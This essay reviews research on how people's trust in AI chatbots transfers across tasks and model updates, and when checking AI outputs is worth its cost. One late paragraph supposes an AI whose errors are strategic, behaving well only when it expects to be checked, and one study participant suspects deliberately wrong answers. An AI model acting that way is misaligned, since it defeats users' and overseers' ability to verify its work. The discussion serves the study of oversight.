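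Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same AI, and someone who doesn't know how well it plans travel can reasonably take some guidance from how well it handles grammar. Ignoring the earlier results entirely would make sense only if participants had reason to think the AI's abilities were unrelated. Carrying over a third of the difference is a fairly cautious guess, though it can still mislead.

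Both confidence and doubt carry over from one task to another, and either can mislead. A person who moved from the images to the grammar questions went from an AI that was right nine times in ten to one that was right only three times in ten. The student may face a less extreme version of this if her chatbot writes excellent prose and she takes that as a sign that its references are good. Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy to be higher were also more likely to let it answer for them.

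Other research suggests that people overestimate how strongly an AI's abilities are correlated. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected high correlations even after seeing evidence against them. However, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes work by Vafa and colleagues in which people who saw how a language model did in mathematics drew conclusions about its physics but not about its knowledge of literature.

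### Why failing at something easy counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux asked which failures people generalise from most. They propose that people judge an AI as they would a person taking a test. A person who can't do long division probably can't do calculus either, so failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

Suppose, for example, that a good student gets 2% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones wrong, while a weak student gets 20% and 80% wrong. You are grading one of them and think each is equally likely. A mistake on a hard problem raises the chance that it's the weak student from 50% to 67%, because the weak student is twice as likely to make it (80% against 40%). A mistake on an easy problem raises the chance from 50% to 91%, because the weak student is ten times as likely to make it (20% against 2%).

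The reasoning fails if a problem's difficulty for people is unrelated to its difficulty for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests to ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. A mistake on an easy problem therefore revealed no more about this model's ability than a mistake on a hard one.

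Participants still treated a failure on an easy problem as more revealing than a failure on a hard one. They estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem, saw its result on another problem, and then estimated again. In the paper's regression, confidence fell about 5 points further after a failure on a problem that 9% of people get wrong than after a failure on one that 77% get wrong. Confidence rose about 13 points more after a success on a hard problem than after a success on an easy one. People may therefore be more inclined to trust an AI too much after an impressive success than to dismiss it after a silly mistake.

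Another experiment tested whether experience corrects this. Participants assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw whether the one they chose solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Yet when participants made a final choice, 34% of those who had worked with a humanlike AI called Morgan gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those who had worked with an AI described as a "black box". The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so these percentages are rough, but an earlier sample of 309 showed a similar difference.

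Dreyfuss and Raux also tested this on parents and parents-to-be, using real wrong answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were useless, but some errors were more understandable than others. If somebody asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable error, and a recommendation for baby food would be a baffling one. After seeing baffling errors, 39% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to parenting articles, compared with 49% after understandable ones. Few went on to use the chatbot, only 1.3% (about 6 people) after baffling errors and 3.3% (about 15) after understandable ones.

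Researchers had noticed this kind of reaction before chatbots. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues in which people distrusted automated detectors that failed on images the people found easy. The main exception is the null result Anthis and colleagues reported for errors in diagram making. Their participants saw ten results at once rather than one, so they had less need to infer the tool's general ability from a single surprising failure.

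On this account, people should generalise strongly from an invented reference, because few human researchers would make up a paper, and one who did would lose all credibility. The student may therefore conclude that her chatbot is no good at anything, and stop using it for work that it does well.

### What might explain the difference

The participants who generalised most broadly had only read about a failure, while the operators had experienced one. Readers of the story about Tammy Dobbs know little about the algorithm except that it is an algorithm, so any conclusion they draw is likely to be about algorithms in general. An operator knows exactly which alarm failed to come on, and so can draw a narrower conclusion.

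However, people who have used an AI themselves sometimes still generalize to other tasks or systems. Participants in the three-task experiment worked with the AI directly and still carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues also describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones.

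The results probably also depend on what is measured. Giving a second algorithm a low rating takes little effort, and people asked about it right after a story about another algorithm may connect the two. Checking takes more effort, and the check has to suit the kind of error. A person might therefore think worse of every chatbot after one bad experience and still check only references. None of these experiments measured whether people checked a second system's work more carefully after a first had made errors, which the student would need to do for her experience to protect her.

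Perceived similarity explains more of the results. Participants stopped treating algorithms differently from people when told that the algorithms came from different contractors. Participants did not hold one person's misconduct against people in general, and they generalized from mathematics to physics but not to literature. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that trust transfers more readily between similar tasks. On this view, the operators judged alarms and diagnoses separately because the two tasks seemed different.

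I would add the amount that people already know about whatever they are judging.

Kentucky's algorithm had no track record for participants to weigh against the news story, whereas the operators had seen 19 correct diagnoses as well as the missed alarms.

The benchmark formula given earlier, (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f), shows how much this can matter. Suppose a bad experience with one chatbot lowers the student's opening estimate of another's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and she gives this estimate the weight of ten observations. The experience lowers her estimate by 20 points before she has seen any answers, by about 7 points after she has checked 20, and by 2 points after she has checked 90. Wariness that spreads from elsewhere should therefore matter most at first and fade as she checks the new chatbot's answers. Unchecked answers don't count in the formula, but if she uses the chatbot and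 hears no complaints, she may relax just as quickly without learning how accurate it is.

The second algorithm in the studies by Longoni and colleagues is the closest of these cases to a successor model, because it is a different system doing the same kind of job and people have no record of its performance. The three-task experiment has the advantage that people experienced the errors themselves, but it is less like an upgrade because the AI stayed the same and the task changed.

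A new AI model usually has the same developer as its predecessor, and often the same name and text box, which should encourage people to treat the two as alike. But the developer also has a strong incentive to stress how different the new model is. That makes its users more like the participants who read that the algorithms had little in common, and who expected no more trouble from the second algorithm than from a person.

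## What happens to wariness when a new model replaces the old one?

The developer of the student's chatbot replaces the model that invented her references. She has never seen the new model make a mistake, and the announcement describes it as a big improvement. No study seems to have compared what the same users checked before and after one deployed language model replaced another. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed a simpler AI system partway through, with or without telling participants.

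### An AI that failed and then improved

The experiment closest to the student's situation is in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024). Its 300 participants judged whether an AI had labelled pictures correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a rectangle or a horse, so an error was obvious. The others showed obscure animals, such as the markhor, or invented shapes with names like "Scleratice". Nobody told participants whether the AI was right, so they had to judge the AI mainly by how it did on the familiar pictures.

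The session had three phases of ten pictures each. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. Before the third phase, four of the five groups each read a different message from the AI: an apology for the errors, a denial of responsibility for them, a promise to do better, or an announcement of an update to the underlying model. The fifth group read no message. Each group had 30 people for each kind of picture.

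Participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 after each phase. The run of errors lowered the average from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. When the AI became accurate again, the group without a message regained only part of its lost trust. In the group that read about an update, trust rose above its first-phase level.

The table shows how far each message raised or lowered the final rating compared with no message, after adjusting for people's earlier trust.

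| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The update message reliably beat no message, the promise and the denial in both tasks. The apology reliably beat only the denial.

A promise and an update both suggest that the AI will do better, but the promise made no difference. Pareek and colleagues think an update also seems to explain the earlier errors, because users can blame them on a model no longer in use. One participant reported feeling less suspicious that the AI had been giving wrong answers on purpose. Adults apparently accept this excuse more readily than preschoolers accepted a blindfold as an excuse for a speaker's mistakes.

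### Was the extra trust a mistake?

The AI had improved, so people had good reason to trust it more in the third phase than in the second. The first phase is a better comparison, because the AI was equally accurate in the first and third phases, but by the end people had also seen it get most of its answers wrong in the second. People who averaged over the whole session would have put its accuracy at 60%, while those who treated the update as a fresh start would have put it at 80%, the same as in the first phase. Neither estimate justifies trusting the AI more than at the beginning.

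A small increase is still defensible if a participant could have scored every answer and treated the second phase as a fault that was now fixed. Laplace's rule, given earlier, puts the chance that the next answer is right at 75% after 8 correct answers out of 10, and at 77% after 16 out of 20. But the participant would need a good deal of faith that the fault won't return.

The message itself raised trust, because the group that read it and the group that read nothing saw an equally accurate AI. But this comparison doesn't show which group was better calibrated. People who read nothing had watched the AI get much worse and then much better for no apparent reason, so they could reasonably fear that it would get worse again. People who read about the update had an explanation that fit the improvement. The ratings don't show who was better calibrated either, because no point on a seven-point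 scale corresponds to being right 80% of the time.

It could have helped to include a sixth group that read about an update while the AI kept making as many errors as before. If that group's trust had also recovered, the message would have outweighed what they could see for themselves. Some participants said the update persuaded them only because the AI then seemed to do better, so a false announcement might not have fooled them for long.

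It is also unclear whether the message changed what people did. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants agreed with each of the AI's labels but did not report agreement rates separately for each message. They found that people were more likely to accept a label for an unfamiliar picture if the AI had just been right about a familiar one. The odds were about 1.6 times as high, so somebody who accepted half the labels after an error would accept about 62% after a correct answer. This is a sensible way to judge an AI's labels for unfamiliar pictures, but it did not help much here, since participants' verdicts on those pictures were right only about half the time.

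The message also differed from a typical product announcement, which would probably say less about the old model's failures. It began by acknowledging that people's trust had fallen and ended with the hope that they could trust the AI again. The other messages began and ended the same way, so this can't explain why the update worked best. After reading about the update, participants waited six seconds, which was meant to make it seem real. The median participant finished the study in 14 minutes, whereas the student may have spent months catching her chatbot's errors.

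### Do people assume that an update helps?

Every update in that experiment came with a real improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, also tested updates that made an AI worse. They had 280 people watch a computer agent play a simple game, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then replaced it with the agent that best matched their corrections, repeating this process five times.

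Most participants watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse. When the agents played on the board where the participant had made the corrections, people chose correctly on only 42.0% of the harmful updates, so they accepted the worse agent more often than not. When the agents played on a board chosen to show how they differed, people chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

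Solomon and colleagues take this as evidence that people assume an update helps unless they see otherwise. But many participants may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a misleading test. The system had picked the new agent because it suited the corrections on that board, so the agent was likely to look good there even if it was worse elsewhere. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of the updates improved play on the board where people had made corrections, but only 65% improved it across a set of 18 boards.

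As Magnus warned, the student also learns little by repeating a question her old chatbot got wrong. She would learn more by asking about several topics she knows well, including some the old chatbot handled correctly.

### What labels change

To isolate the effect of a version name, researchers would have to show people the same answers under different names. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) compares pension advice from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but GPT-4 Turbo recommends riskier portfolios, so any difference in how people respond could come from the advice rather than the name.

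Research on other labels suggests that they change opinions more easily than behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter them, and some were warned about this first. The warnings slightly lowered trust in the AI's performance, by about 0.11 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports that people expected to do better on a computer task when they believed an AI was helping them, but their ratings after the task showed no such difference. A version name might likewise raise the student's hopes for a new model without affecting her opinion of it for long.

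An experiment on explanations also found little effect on behavior. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous with an AI's help. The AI justified each verdict by highlighting two features, such as the texture of the cap. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. For the next 15, all three groups got the same verdicts with different explanations. One group saw the features the old model would have highlighted, another saw a partly different set, and the third saw an almost entirely different set.

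People noticed when the explanations changed, but the groups did not differ reliably in how much they trusted the AI or how often they followed it. A second experiment used loan applications, where participants already had ideas about what matters. Their trust ratings rose when the new explanations fitted those ideas better and fell when they fitted worse, but the change again had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI.

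Wang and Yin told every group about the update, so their results can't isolate the effect of the announcement. Among the 98 participants who had best understood the first model, those who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the AI had become more accurate. If people interpret any change as an improvement, they may become less wary of a new model just because it sounds different from the old one.

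### Changes that nobody announces

Users often aren't told when a model changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about changes to models already in use. Seven of them also run a chatbot, and none of the seven publishes which dated version of its model the chatbot is using. Most of the nine keep public release notes, but fewer than half document changes in how an existing model behaves. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over nineteen months. What the student has learned about her chatbot's errors could therefore go out of date without her knowing.

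A user might still notice that something had changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with 252 people who used face recognition to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person ran eight searches, and each search used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model, chosen at random. The old model returned an average of 378 candidates, while the new one returned only 20 and ranked the correct matches much higher.

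After each search, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They said the model had changed in 57% of cases where it had and 62% of cases where it had not. Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at spotting a change than at recognising that nothing had changed, but a tendency to answer "different" would produce the same numbers. Each search also usually involved a new portrait, so its results would have looked different even if the model had stayed the same.

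People nevertheless rated the new model as more accurate, at 34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. Their opinions followed the quality of the results even though they couldn't tell which model had produced them. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that trust can adjust to a new model without an announcement. But people could inspect the faces themselves, whereas the student can't judge a reference just by looking at it.

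Suspecting that the model had changed did not make participants noticeably more careful. They scrolled through about two more results but did not compare more faces or spend more time. The better model did not help them much. They found 63% of the correct matches with it, compared with 56% with the old one, and accepted wrong matches about as often.

Mohanty and colleagues also studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs. The site had added the new model alongside the old one, and users could switch between them. Over two weeks, each person investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for the other 19. They knew which model was new, but nobody had told them how it differed, and they came up with conflicting theories. One thought the old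 model was slower, although both took the same time.

These ten people come closest to real users encountering a successor, because they already knew the old model from their own work. But they could keep using the old model, and one recommended running both together. Disagreement between the two would show where to look more closely, though agreement would prove less, since both might make the same mistake. Users can't make this comparison once the old model has been withdrawn.

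### A better model that fails in new places

Experienced users often learn where a model tends to go wrong and concentrate their checking there. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) explain how switching to a more accurate model can make this knowledge misleading. In their example, a doctor uses an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital, and she learns that she can trust its predictions about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors about elderly patients.

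Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old version makes 50 errors, all about younger ones. She reviews its predictions for younger patients, catching 40 of the errors and missing 10. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all about elderly patients, and she accepts its predictions for them without review, so she misses all 20. The number of errors that affect her decisions has doubled, even though the AI makes fewer than half as many as before.

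In software, an update is backward compatible if it still works with what people built for the old version. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to AI and measure compatibility as

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

In the example, C is 930/950, or about 98%. This high score understates the harm, because C counts every new error equally and these 20 all fall where the doctor has stopped checking. The paper therefore also defines compatibility for a particular user, where an update is compatible if it adds no errors in the cases where she already trusts the AI.

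The researchers studied the problem with an online game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every verdict would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

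Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some players. They did better when the update removed some of the old errors without adding new ones. When it added new kinds of error, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not been updated, because they had to learn the new pattern. They could learn it because they saw the result of every round, feedback that chatbot users usually don't get.

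Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained simple prediction models on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000. The new models were more accurate, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct predictions, depending on the task and the type of model. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

L_c = L + λD

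L is the usual measure of error, D measures errors on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much D counts. A moderate penalty often reduced accuracy only slightly. These were small models trained on little data, so we can infer almost nothing about chatbots from the percentages. But language models also change considerably between releases. *The Moving Target* (2026) found that trustworthiness test scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points over eight releases of open-source chat models, and recommends repeating the tests for each new release.

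Chatbot users may have less to unlearn than the doctor when a model is updated, because they may never have formed a settled view of the old one. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports that its participants did not keep a stable picture of the language models they used, and might treat one as a calculator and then as a collaborator. But such users also have less knowledge of the old model's errors to apply to the new one.

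Habits can become outdated even if they don't rest on a clear theory. If the student checks only references, and the new model's errors are mostly in its summaries, she will keep checking the wrong thing. Somebody with a vaguer distrust of AI might catch more of the new errors, but would also check a lot that is right. Knowing one model's weaknesses precisely helps while that model is in use, but much of that knowledge may be useless after an upgrade.

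### Reactions to real releases

Announcing a new chatbot model doesn't always improve users' opinion of it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares opinions before and after major releases, drawing on about 668,000 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the negative share fell by 10.5 points and the positive share rose by 5.3.

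Many complaints about GPT-5 came from people who had lost a model they liked. Some missed GPT-4o as a companion, while others reported that the change had disrupted their writing or coding. Participants in Pareek and colleagues' experiment had just watched the old version fail, so they had little reason to miss it. Users may therefore be wary of a successor because they valued the old model, rather than because they had learned to expect errors from it. That kind of wariness wouldn't necessarily lead them to check facts.

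The posts are also weak evidence about reliance. Different people may have posted before and after each release, and Reddit users who discuss AI tend to be more technically engaged than most. More importantly, a post doesn't show which of the AI's answers its author checks.

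## Is it a mistake to check less as a model improves?

Suppose the student looked up every reference from her old chatbot, but a year later looks up only one in ten from its successor. She may have become complacent, or she may have noticed that the new model seldom invents references and found better uses for her time. We can't tell which from the drop in checking alone. To judge whether checking less is a mistake, we need to know how much time and effort each check takes and how much harm it is likely to prevent.

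### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. A check saves L only if the answer is wrong and the check catches it, so on average it saves p × d × L. It is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

A hypothetical user has 1,000 tasks and pays $1 for each check. Her old model is wrong on 10% of the tasks, and a check catches 80% of its errors. Her new model is wrong on only 1%, but its errors are more convincing, so a check catches half of them.

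| Model and loss per error | Errors | Total cost without checking | Total cost with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, $50 | 100 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| New model, $50 | 10 | $500 | $1,250 |
| New model, $5,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $26,000 |

With the old model, checking costs $1,000 and misses 20 errors, which cost another $1,000. With the new model, checking still costs $1,000 but catches only 5 errors, which would have cost $250. Someone who keeps checking is therefore $750 worse off than someone who stops. If each error costs $5,000 instead of $50, however, catching those 5 saves $25,000.

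The user should therefore check less as the model improves, by cutting the checks where little is at stake. Rearranged, the rule is to check when L is more than c / (p × d), which is $12.50 for the old model and $200 for the new one.

The new model makes a tenth as many errors, which alone would move the line to $125. The line moves the rest of the way because the errors are harder to catch. Checking less because errors have become more convincing is somewhat perverse, and sometimes it is better to improve the check instead.

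*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which studies chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, gives a similar rule for choosing between checks. A more thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the product of the loss from an error, the chance of an error, and the additional share of errors the check catches. Suppose the student catches 50% of the new model's errors by searching for each paper's title, and 90% by also reading its abstract. Reading the abstract is then worth up to 20 cents per reference when an error costs $50, and up to $20 when it costs $5,000.

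She doesn't have to treat every reference alike, either. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses when to rely on a cheap check and when to pay for a costly one that settles the matter. The best policy is to accept an answer if the cheap check's result means it is very likely to be right, reject it if it is very likely to be wrong, and pay for the costly check otherwise. If the costly check costs $1, accepting a wrong answer costs $50 and rejecting a right one costs $5, she should accept answers with more than a 98% chance of being right, reject those with less than a 20% chance, and pay to check the rest.

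### How much should the old model's record count?

The rule needs a value for p, and the student doesn't know how often a model she has just met is wrong. She does know about the old one. Say she saw 10 errors in 100 uses of it. She can carry that record over to the new model at a discount, by giving it a weight w between 0 and 1. If she then uses the new model 20 times without noticing an error, her estimate of its error rate is

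10w / (100w + 20)

The formula comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible error rate is. Two numbers set its shape, and they work like counts of wrong and right answers. With 10 wrong and 90 right, the curve is a fairly narrow hump around 10%. With 1 wrong and 9 right, the average is still 10%, but the hump is much wider because ten answers are weaker evidence than a hundred. Each new answer adds one to the matching count, and the estimate is the number wrong divided by the total. The weight w shrinks both of the old counts before the new answers come in. (This is the benchmark formula given earlier, with S equal to 100w, turned round to estimate errors instead of accuracy.)

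If errors cost $50 each and a $1 check catches half of them, checking pays as long as she thinks the error rate is above 4%. The table shows how the weight affects her estimate and how many error-free answers it takes to bring her estimate down to 4%.

| Weight on the old record (w) | Estimate after 20 answers | Answers needed to reach 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 2 |

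Two people with the same experience of both models can reasonably behave very differently. One may still be checking after a hundred good answers while the other stops almost at once, without either miscalculating, because they disagree about how well the old model's reliability predicts the new one's.

All three estimates start at 10%, so the weight affects only how quickly she revises her estimate. Someone who has good reason to expect a better model, such as published tests on her kind of task, should also start with a lower estimate.

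Medical statisticians face a closely related problem when they decide how much patients in an earlier trial should count in a new one. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* works through an almost identical calculation, in which a pilot trial of 100 patients gets less than full weight. *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors* explains the usual principle that the old data should count for more the more closely they resemble the new data. The weight ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which pools them with the new.

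For the student, w should depend on how similar the two models are at the task in question. It should be high if the new model is a minor revision of the old one. If the new model searches the literature and its predecessor wrote references from memory, w should be low for references, though perhaps higher for summaries. An announcement that the new model is a great improvement is little help in setting w for either task.

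She will rarely be able to put an exact number on this, but she may not need one. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* describes varying the weight to find the "tipping point" at which the decision changes. After 20 answers without an error, her tipping point is about 0.13. If she thinks the right weight is between 0.3 and 0.6, she should keep checking wherever in that range it falls.

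### Being sure that the new model is better

Judging a new model by the old one's record can be too optimistic, even if one is certain that the new model is at least as good. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* for safety-critical software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but the point holds for any source that is replaced and then tested.

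Suppose, for example, that the student thought it equally likely that her old model made up half its references or none of them. She is certain that the new model makes up 5% if the old one made up half, and none otherwise. She checks 20 of the new model's references and all are real. If she applies her beliefs about the old model, she will conclude that the new one is practically perfect, because a model that made up half its references would have about a one in a million chance of passing this test. But a model that makes up 5% would pass 36% of the time, so she should still think there is roughly a one in four chance that she has that model.

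A short test will usually expose a terrible model but often miss a mediocre one. If an upgrade makes a terrible model mediocre, a short run of good answers therefore becomes weaker evidence that the model is reliable, even though the model has improved.

Littlewood and colleagues also calculate how often a new system might fail, given only a belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the old system is known to fail 10% of the time and an assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, its expected failure rate could be as high as 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). This is extremely pessimistic, because it assumes that the new system fails every time if it is worse at all. Few chatbot users need to be so careful, but the calculation shows that the reassurance in "probably better" depends heavily on how bad the new system is assumed to be if it is worse.

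### When no errors turn up

The carry-over formula treats every use without a noticed error as a correct answer. If the student has stopped checking, she will notice hardly any invented references, whatever the true rate. After 1,000 unchecked answers, her estimate would fall to 0.9%, even with a weight of 1. Her estimate for the old model would have fallen in the same way if she had never checked its answers.

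People miss many errors even when they check. If an improved model is still wrong 10% of the time and a user notices half of its errors, she has a 36% chance of noticing none in 20 answers. When she estimates the model's accuracy, she should count only the answers she has verified, and allow for errors her checks may have missed.

A user needs to check about 300 answers, and find them all correct, before she can say with 95% confidence that a new model's error rate is below 1%. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of giving 300 right answers in a row. If one answer is wrong, she needs to check about 470. Twenty correct answers show with the same confidence only that the rate is below 14%, so she can't rule out that the new model is as bad as the old one.

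At a minute each, 300 lookups would take the student five hours. If she gets 2,000 references a year, she could look up one in seven, chosen at random so that she doesn't test only those that look odd. But if the developer replaces the model before she has finished, she has to decide again how much of the record still applies.

Many of these lookups would be too expensive under the checking rule, because it includes only the benefit of catching a possible error in the answer at hand. A check also helps her estimate p, which determines what she should do with hundreds of later answers, so checking is more valuable than the rule implies. This is especially true just after a model is replaced, when she knows least. A user who follows the rule strictly from the first day could save a few dollars on checks and never learn that her estimate of p was wrong.

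The figure of 300 also assumes that errors are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what one can conclude about software when they may not be. Suppose the student checks ten references on each of 30 topics, and the model tends to get all the references on a topic right or all of them wrong. She then has closer to 30 independent results than 300, and these can show only that the model fails on fewer than about 10% of topics. If all 300 references were about sleep and memory, she would learn little from them about how the model does on law.

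The problem is worse if an AI's errors are strategic. If it behaved well only when it could tell that somebody would check, users could learn nothing about its unchecked answers from the ones they verified, however many they verified. Random checks solve this problem only if the AI can't predict them.

### Longer tasks

So far the cost of a check has stayed at $1 while the model improved, but in practice people give better models bigger jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer. *AI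 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Longer tasks change both the cost of a check and its expected benefit. If a skilled person paid $50 an hour needs eight hours to check a task, the check costs $400. If the error rate is 1% and the check catches half the errors, it is worth doing only when an error would cost more than $80,000, so people who follow the rule would not check most long tasks.

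But there is no reason to expect a 1% error rate on such work. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at the limit that METR measures. With p at 50%, the same $400 check is worth its price once an error costs more than $1,600. Whether users should check a better model less depends on which tasks they give it. If they keep giving it the same tasks, p falls, but if they always give it the longest tasks it can handle, p may hardly change. In that case, they would be wrong to check less just because the model has improved.

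Some long tasks remain quick to check. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, however long the program took to write. Newsroom America contrasts such work with choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. METR had models design new evaluations, which took experts to judge. Its own researchers did so and considered none of them useful.

The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, just to measure human performance, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If verifying a task of that length took as long as doing it, one person would need nearly five years of full-time work to verify 300 answers, and the model would be out of use long before then.

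### When the loss falls on somebody else

The user in the worked example pays the full cost of every error. If she paid only part of it, she would check too little even if she applied the rule perfectly. Suppose an error by the new model costs $5,000, of which she pays $50 and her clients pay the rest. Checking 1,000 tasks would cost her $1,000 and catch five errors, saving her only $250, so she doesn't check. But catching those errors would have saved her and her clients $25,000 in total, so her decision leaves them $24,000 worse off overall.

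An upgrade can lower a user's costs while exposing her clients to more errors. Suppose the new model is wrong on 2.4% of tasks and her checks would still catch 80% of its errors. If each error costs her $50, a check saves 96 cents on average but costs $1, so she stops checking. Her costs per 1,000 tasks fall from $2,000 to $1,200, so she is right to be pleased with the upgrade. But her clients now see all 24 of the new model's errors, up from the 20 that got past her checks with the old model.

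*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar conflict between workers and employers. A worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to the AI and check the result. She knows how accurate the AI is and chooses whatever is best for her, but the employer has more at stake. Huang and colleagues find that a tiny difference in how well she can spot errors, or in how good the AI is, can move her from one of these options to another.

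They also find that a better AI can leave the employer worse off. In their example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose a worker is right 75% of the time, spends effort worth 1 on each task, and can't spot the AI's errors at all. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she averages 3.5 by doing the task herself and 3.1 by handing it over, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 70%, handing the task over gives her 3.8, so she switches. The employer's average payoff, which is reduced by 30% of any effort she spends, then falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

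This harm is temporary in the example. Once the AI is right about 74% of the time, the employer is no worse off than before. The risky period is when the AI is good enough that the worker stops doing the task but still worse at it than she is.

Huang and colleagues apply their analysis to real records from one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician fully matched the experts' diagnoses in 17 cases when working alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 14. With help, the clinician took about a third less time. The two-case difference is far too small to show that the AI made the clinician worse, and the paper presents the exercise only as an illustration. The time saved is consistent with the idea that a person may gain from using an AI without getting better results.

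### Checking that protects other users

One user's checking can also protect people who don't check, if it gives developers a reason to be careful. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this as a game between users and developers in *Trust or Check?*. A developer can make a safe AI, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. They define trusting users as those who have started checking less often.

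Users have five strategies. Some always use the AI without checking, and some never use it. Some check every time and stop using it after seeing unsafe behaviour. The last two groups start out the same way but check less often after a run of consistent results. One group checks only occasionally after three safe rounds in a row, and the other stays away after three unsafe rounds but occasionally checks the AI again. Users and developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

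The game has three stable long-run outcomes. Users may abandon AI while developers make it unsafe, which is possible whenever unsafe AI does users more harm than good. Everybody may use unsafe AI, which requires that it still benefits users and that the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Or everybody may use safe AI, which requires a penalty larger than that cost. Bashir and colleagues conclude that good outcomes need both meaningful penalties and checking that is easy enough for users to keep doing some of it.

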